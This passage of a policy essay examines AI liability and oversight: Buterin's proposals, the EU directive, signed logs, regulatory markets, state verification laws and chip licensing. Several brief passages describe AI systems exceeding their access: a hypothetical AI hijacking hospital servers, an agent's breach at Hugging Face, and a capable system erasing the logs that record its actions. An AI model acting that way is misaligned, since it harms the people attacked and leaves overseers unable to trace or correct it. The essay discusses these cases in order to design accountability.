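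Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. They suggest learning from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear plants to carry insurance but caps their liability. Weil, replying to them, objects that a cap removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. He thinks a cap suits nuclear power better than AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe.

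### Buterin's first resort

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain whose users reversed the DAO theft, and has long promoted zero-knowledge proofs. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) still puts liability first among the measures he would support if advanced AI turned out to be dangerous and close.

Buterin likes liability because it does not depend on the details of current technology. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a strong model for about $6 million. A liability rule applies whatever the training cost. Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as calling liability "a very general-purpose approach that avoids overfit".

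Buterin would place liability first on the people who use AI, because they decide what it does. If they have to pay for the damage, they will prefer tools they can control to agents that act on their own. Some users are too poor or too well hidden to pay, but he argues that the typical customer of an AI company is neither, and that customers who fear lawsuits will demand safer products. He also considers it reasonable to hold developers and companies that offer AI services liable.

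His most unusual suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable too. If an AI system broke into a hospital's servers and used them to black out a city, the hospital would owe damages. This would give everyone with a computer a reason to secure it. It would also make one victim of an attack pay the others, and a small hospital has little chance of keeping out an attacker that gets past professional security teams.

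If liability proved too weak, Buterin would add a way to pause industrial AI hardware. Each machine would stop unless three major international institutions signed a permission every week. If they withheld it, they could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Cryptography would enforce the pause, but the institutions would decide when to begin it. Buterin regards both measures as temporary, and he concedes that liability does not cover armed forces, which he considers the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

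### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will give victims much stronger rights against software makers. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and defines software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful, and it cannot exclude this liability by contract. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

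The rules on evidence matter most for AI. A victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. *Accountable Algorithms* suggested a similar inference against an agency that would not open its commitments. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

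Suppose a hospital's prescribing software contains another company's language model, and the model recommends an overdose that injures a patient. The patient can claim the full amount from either company if the model was defective and made the software defective. If one company is insolvent, the other still has to pay. If neither can pay, member states may compensate the patient from a special fund, preferably not at taxpayers' expense. The directive does not require states to create such a fund, nor does it require developers to carry insurance.

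The directive also has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. Individuals can claim only for injury, or for damaged property or lost data that they did not use purely for work. A developer also avoids liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers may often rely on this defence, because their models fail in ways that surprise even them. However, the developer must prove this for the whole period in which it controls the product, so a company that can still update its model cannot ignore what researchers discover after the sale.

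Each member state has to put the directive into national law, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported in June that many had made little progress. Models already on the market stay under the old rules, which date from 1985 and do not mention software.

### Finding out who caused the harm

A victim needs someone to sue, even under generous rules on evidence. Omohundro, who proposed provable contracts, argues that liability will be useless against advanced AI because nobody will be able to trace the damage to its source. A capable system could break into the computers that record its actions and erase the record. People can also download an open model, retrain it at home and use it anonymously. Meta has reported more than a billion downloads of its open Llama models.

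The Hugging Face breach supports part of this argument, because the public learned whose agent was responsible only when OpenAI came forward, and a criminal would have kept quiet. Still, many harms have an obvious source. The hospital knows which company supplied its model, and a user of a companion chatbot knows which app he was talking to.

Omohundro proposes a signed record of each model's origin and later changes. Cloud companies would hash the models that people build on their machines and sign the records. Social networks, email providers and drone makers would then refuse to deal with any AI system without such a record. He accepts that nobody can police every model on the open internet, so someone with a private computer could still avoid the scheme.

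Even a perfect record of the model's origin would not establish liability when the chain of causes is long. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model from which Chinese developers learn enough to catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a dangerous system, which causes an accident. No court would hold Meta responsible, though its decision made the accident more likely. Nor could any individual claim damages if AI-written lies swung an election. Weil accepts that these cases need other policies, possibly including direct regulation of open models.

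The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, has the opposite worry. It warns in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* that if courts regularly make developers pay when customers misuse general-purpose tools, only the largest companies may be able to stay in the market. Weil answers that strict liability discourages a product only when its risks outweigh its benefits, and that governments can subsidise benefits that developers are not paid for. This assumes that courts can measure harm fairly accurately, but a small company facing one unpredictable jury may still give up a useful product.

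### Logs and proofs as evidence

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing and safety measures at AI companies makes it hard to establish who should be liable. Signed logs would remove some of this difficulty. If every answer carried a signature tied to a particular model, the developer could not blame an older version, and the hospital could not blame the model for a nurse's typing error. If someone outside the company also kept the log's hashes, an employee or AI system could not delete an entry without leaving a visible gap.

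Better evidence also changes how much care a developer takes. Suppose the developer considering the $20 million safeguard is rich enough to pay the full $10 billion. If victims could trace the harm to the developer in only 20% of cases, the safeguard would reduce its expected payments by $10 million, half the safeguard's cost. If signed logs raised that share to 80%, the safeguard would reduce them by $40 million. A developer that understood this might prefer not to keep logs. The European presumption against defendants who withhold evidence makes withholding it riskier, but a court cannot order a company to hand over evidence it does not have.

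Zero-knowledge proofs could help when the evidence is secret. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice that litigants often face between revealing too much and proving nothing. Its first example is TargetSmart, which supplies voter data to Democratic campaigns. TargetSmart showed its code and client information to an investment firm that was considering a deal, and later alleged that the firm represented its main competitor and had leaked the material despite signing a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement lets the victim seek damages after a leak, but it can't make the information secret again.

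Bamberger and colleagues propose that the two sides in a trade secret case prove whether their customer lists or programs are similar without showing them to each other. They hope such proofs will "augment (and potentially replace) existing law and practice". Here the proofs would replace the exchange of secret files, but a judge would still have to decide how much similarity amounts to copying and whether the files each side used in the proof were its real ones.

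In the patient's case, the developer could use the same method to prove, for example, how many of its committed test cases involved children, without revealing any of them. In Europe, where courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, a developer might offer this proof instead of its files. The patient's lawyer should be wary of accepting, because the files might contain something she had not thought to ask about, such as the dropped children's cases in the audit example.

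| Question in the patient's case | What a signed log or proof could show |
|---|---|
| Which model recommended 12 milligrams? | The exact version |
| Did the patient receive that dose? | Nothing, unless the pump also keeps a signed log |
| Did the dose cause the injury? | Nothing; this needs medical evidence |
| Was the model defective? | Its score on a fixed test, but not how safe it should have been |
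| Did the developer take reasonable care? | Which tests it ran, but not which it should have run |

### Why a valid proof does not show reasonable care

Negligence depends on what the developer should have done, so a court has to compare what the developer did with precautions it could have taken. American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L.

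Suppose a filter that blocked doses above the recommended maximum would cost the developer $100,000 a year and prevent five serious injuries a year, each costing $200,000. The expected loss without the filter is $1 million a year, so leaving it out is negligent by this test. The developer could still prove that the tested model was the one in use, that it calculated every answer correctly and that its published error rate was accurate, because none of these proofs concerns the missing filter.

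The proofs might even help the patient, because a developer that has proved an error rate of just under 1 in 1,000 cannot easily claim it did not expect errors. The court would then ask what the developer did about them, and would need engineers to say what a filter costs and doctors to say how many injuries it would prevent.

Strict liability avoids this inquiry, so a signed record of which model acted would settle more of the case. Under the European rule, which falls in between, the developer's care does not matter, but the judge still has to decide whether a hospital patient is entitled to expect a model that gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in a thousand answers.

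## Ways of combining technical proof with public authority

Courts set standards of care one case at a time, usually after someone has been hurt. The other methods also leave some of the four tasks of oversight to somebody else:

| Task | Verification | Disclosure | Audit | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Does nothing | Supports: shows current practice | Supports: exposes weak rules | Performs, case by case |
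| Obtaining information | Performs, for facts it can measure | Performs, if the company is honest | Performs, with enough access | Supports: courts can order evidence |
| Judging conduct | Supports: supplies evidence | Supports: lets outsiders compare companies | Performs, but cannot bind the company | Performs |
| Imposing consequences | Supports: can block a mismatched file | Supports: bad publicity | Supports: others can act on findings | Performs, if the defendant can pay |

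Several writers and legislatures have therefore proposed combinations, in which officials keep some of these tasks and technology or private experts take over others.

### Accepting a proof in place of a form or a visit

A government can keep a rule and change only what counts as evidence of compliance. American export controls on AI chips, for example, depend partly on documents that exporters fill in themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

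O'Gara and colleagues suggest verifying where chips are. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a key that never leaves the hardware. If the signed reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look nearer without extracting the key.

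Reliable location reports would give honest owners an easier way to show compliance. O'Gara and colleagues think such reports might also let the US government avoid extending its controls to countries that smugglers ship through. But they expect officials would need extremely high confidence in the reports before lifting any existing controls.

Some rules about a model's behaviour are also precise enough that compliance can be proved. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard that requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. A secure enclave could run this test and send the regulator two signed percentages in place of a compliance file. The proof would work equally well whatever the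 government chose to forbid. The regulation behind this standard, for example, requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values".

Signed reports of a model's hash could also replace many inspections of hospitals' AI systems. If inspectors visit each of 500 hospitals once a year, a hospital that switches to an untested model just after a visit could use it for almost a year before an inspector notices. Daily reports would cut that to a day, and the regulator might reduce its visits from 500 to 25 a year. It would still need some visits to look for unreported versions and to check that the reporting equipment is genuine.

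The same evidence might satisfy several authorities. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects that one verification system could show compliance with company standards, domestic law and international agreements, which would lower costs. This is plausible for a fact such as which model is in use, but less so for matters that laws define differently, such as reportable incidents.

### Regulatory markets

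Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, want governments to delegate more than the checking of AI systems. They object to both of the usual approaches because officials lack the technical skill to write detailed rules quickly enough, and when industry writes the rules, unelected people make decisions about values. Their example is an international standards document on AI bias, which offers statistical measures for a question that courts settle by legal argument.

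Their solution is a market in regulation. For self-driving cars, it would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Each car company must hire one of them, but can choose which and can switch later.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements and monitors the company, perhaps by using AI to look for risky driving in the cars' data. The government can authorise it to collect fines.
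5. The government tracks accidents among each regulator's clients, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator with poor results.

Companies might hire whichever regulator is most lenient. Hadfield and Clark argue that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because any regulator that missed the government's target would lose its licence.

That reply is convincing for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 1% chance. After five years, the lax regulator would still have about a 95% chance of a clean record, so the government could not tell them apart by their results.

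Hadfield and Clark's example of a rare disaster relies on expert judgement. Developers of the most advanced models would have to hire a licensed company to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. A public expert group would license companies whose testing "warrants high confidence" that the model cannot be misused in this way, and would decide what that phrase means as the technology changes. In practice, the group would mostly judge the companies' methods.

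The threat that a private regulator could lose its licence also has to be believable. Hadfield and Clark say this requires enough regulators for companies to switch between them, and they suggest limiting each one's market share. The few leading AI developers may not provide enough work to support several regulators, and a government with only two might hesitate to revoke one's licence.

### Independent verification organisations

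Several American states have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that checks AI systems with some form of state approval. Its main advocate is Fathom, a non-profit group. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Virginia's governor had signed the first IVO law, but that law only orders a study. Connecticut and California have since gone further, and two members of Congress have published a draft bill:

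| | California | Connecticut | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed 9 September 2026 | Passed in 2026; pilot starts October 2027 and ends March 2031 | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | Large frontier developers must, twice a year |
| Who decides how to measure risk? | Verifiers propose their own metrics | Verifiers propose acceptable levels of risk and ways to measure them | A federal centre sets standards of practice; verifiers judge each developer's safeguards |
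| Who approves and removes verifiers? | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection | The federal centre |
| Legal effect | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit | A certificate is evidence in some private lawsuits | The centre can refer findings to the Attorney General |

The California column is based on the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and procedures for removing verifiers, for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading applications. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

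The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five verifiers of AI models. The commissioner can remove a verifier if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the harm reflects a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after the pilot begins, so there may be few results to assess by then.

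The federal draft appears in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the state's bill. The analysis also quotes a stricter proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argued in June that frontier models should have to undergo testing by qualified outsiders and that the government should be able to block unsafe ones.

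Hadfield and Clark's model is democratic because government sets the acceptable level of risk, and California and Connecticut both depart from it on this point. In Connecticut, a verifier drafts the definition of acceptable risk in its application. Officials can reject an application if the definition is too lax, but the verifier decides what definition they consider. California requires working groups to consult widely but does not require the agency to set a maximum level of risk.

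BSA, a software industry group, objected in August that state approval could lock in particular tests before the methods are mature. This is a real danger because the science is young, although both states let verifiers propose new methods. Verifiers may also depend on more than fees from the companies they examine. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report, says that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

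### What a certificate should be worth in court

California's bill originally gave certified developers much more protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that certification would have been an affirmative defence, which would defeat a claim for injury or property damage even if the developer had been careless, unless there was intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

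The bill's author then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a certified developer took proper care unless the evidence shows otherwise. The final law says only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

The choice among these versions could decide the case of the patient who received three times the correct dose. Under the original bill, a certificate would have ended her claim. Under the presumption, she would have needed evidence of carelessness, such as an engineer's email warning about overdoses. Under the final law, the court weighs the audit along with the other evidence.

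Connecticut's act allows a certificate as evidence only when a private person sues over an injury or property damage of the kind the verifier checked for. A company can't use it against the state. The rule also doesn't apply to developers that acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

Supporters of the original California bill argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could write better standards and update them sooner. Legal protection would also have given developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme. The committee's staff feared that, with this protection on offer, verifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, and certified developers would have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers. The committee also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped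 to become a verifier itself.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, told the committee that courts can already consider whether a company followed good industry standards. If so, the final law adds little, and careful developers may see no reason to pay for a voluntary audit. Compulsory verification would solve this without offering immunity as a reward. A coalition of civil society groups recommended roughly that, asking legislators to regulate AI like other products that can do substantial harm.

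### Publicly owned tests

Whoever checks AI systems needs good tests, and a public body could supply them. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, says in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the effort's biggest mistake was not placing engineers inside the leading laboratories. He compares today's testing to a chip factory where engineers inspect only finished chips, so they can tell that a chip has failed but not which step caused the failure.

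Taylor wants NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to build public tests with help from engineers who work alongside the developers. The first tests would cover child safety, defence against biological threats, and ways to tell where synthetic images and text came from. Federal agencies would then require evidence from these tests when they buy AI systems, including which limits were checked, how, and with what uncertainty. NIST has run a similar programme for cryptography since 1995, which validates encryption products against a public standard, and Taylor credits it with creating a market for trustworthy products.

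Publishing the tests might help people evade them. Taylor answers that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public too, and that people trust them because they are public. But the comparison only partly works, because a published encryption method stays secure only while each user's key is secret. The equivalent for a safety test would be to publish the methods and marking rules but keep the questions secret until each developer has committed to a model. Outsiders could then criticise the test without knowing the answers.

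### Oversight that sees less

Harack argues that verification can also make inspections less intrusive. A human inspector who visits a laboratory may notice and remember things unrelated to the inspection. A program can report only the answer to the agreed question and then erase everything else, and both sides can read its code beforehand. This matters most between rival states, but a company that fears leaks might also let an auditor's program examine data it would never show the auditor.

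He thinks existing enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but for state secrets he favours the jointly guarded data centre described earlier.

Even a program that gives only yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the inspector may ask enough questions. Twenty questions are enough to find a number between one and a million, because each answer can halve the range. The two sides therefore have to agree on the number of questions as well as the code.

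### How verification can increase state power

Hardware that makes oversight less intrusive for a company can also give the government more power. O'Gara and colleagues describe *offline licensing*, in which an AI chip works only while it holds a valid licence signed by an authority. They note the risk of surveillance, but such hardware would also let officials switch chips off. For example, they suggest that location reports could help officials deactivate smuggled chips.

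Governments can already seize computers, but they usually have to send someone and justify the seizure to a court. If chips needed licences that expired, officials could shut a company down by not renewing them, just as they could by withholding a guarantee processor's updates. The federal appeals court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. If the company's chips had needed a new licence every 90 days, officials could have stopped them all before the judges ruled. Longer licences would protect companies better, but they would also let a dangerous project run longer.

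The proposed safeguards each deal with part of this problem:

- *Open designs* let outsiders check that a chip reports only what the law allows. They do not restrain an official who misuses a power that the design includes.
- *Limited queries* restrict what officials can learn, but not whether they can switch a chip off.
- *Shared keys* prevent one authority from acting alone, if the rules are right. Buterin's weekly permission would need signatures from all three institutions, so any one of them could stop the hardware by refusing. If two signatures were enough, stopping it would take two refusals.
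- *Narrow scope* keeps most people's computers out of the system. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that advanced AI chips made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023.

A legislature could also keep a licence valid while a court hears an appeal, with an exception for emergencies. But officials would want to call every dispute an emergency, so a judge would need to be able to review such claims quickly. Gomes points out that hardware controls do not by themselves create institutional accountability, and this applies to the officials who hold the keys as much as to the companies that own the chips.

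### From the rule to the remedy

A combined scheme for the hospital model could work as follows:

1. The *legislature* requires AI models that recommend drug doses to meet a safety standard, and authorises the health regulator to set it.
2. The *regulator* consults patients, doctors and developers. It sets a limit of 1 dangerous answer in 1,000, separately for adults and children, and requires a filter that blocks doses above the recommended maximum.
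3. A *public laboratory* publishes the test method and writes fresh questions, which it keeps secret.
4. The *developer* publishes cryptographic commitments to the model and the filter.
5. A *licensed verifier*, which the regulator chooses and a levy on developers pays for, runs the test in an enclave. Pharmacists mark the answers, and the verifier interviews the developer's staff before signing a certificate for that exact version.
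6. Each *hospital's computer* refuses to run any other version and sends the regulator a daily signed report. Inspectors visit a few hospitals to look for versions that nobody has reported.
7. A patient receives 12 milligrams instead of 4. The *hospital* reports the injury, and a signed log identifies the model that recommended the dose.
8. The *regulator* questions the developer and the verifier. It can suspend the certificate, fine the developer or revoke the verifier's licence.
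9. The patient sues, and a *court* decides whether the developer is liable. The certificate is evidence but not a defence. If the patient wins, the developer's compulsory insurance pays.

The scheme relies mostly on technology to fix the model's identity, record the test and check what each hospital runs, but people must still make awkward decisions about what the results mean. To support the limit at 95% confidence, a model must give 3,000 answers for adults and 3,000 for children without an error. A model that errs once in 10,000 answers, a tenth of the error rate the rule allows, still has about a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in those 6,000. The regulator would have to decide beforehand whether such a model can take a larger test in which a few errors are acceptable.

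Certification can also delay repairs. If the developer corrects the fault behind the overdose within hours, the corrected model will have a different hash, so the hospitals' computers will reject it and keep running the faulty version. If the regulator suspends that version's certificate, the computers will have no model to run. Certifying the corrected model would require pharmacists to mark another 6,000 answers, which could take weeks.

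Connecticut's act leaves a similar problem to its verifiers, which must have procedures for reassessing a model after a "material change". In an emergency, a regulator might prefer to decide itself whether hospitals can use the corrected model before anyone has fully tested it. It would have to weigh the risk of a hurried repair against the risk of leaving doctors to prescribe without the software, and answer for the decision if it was wrong.
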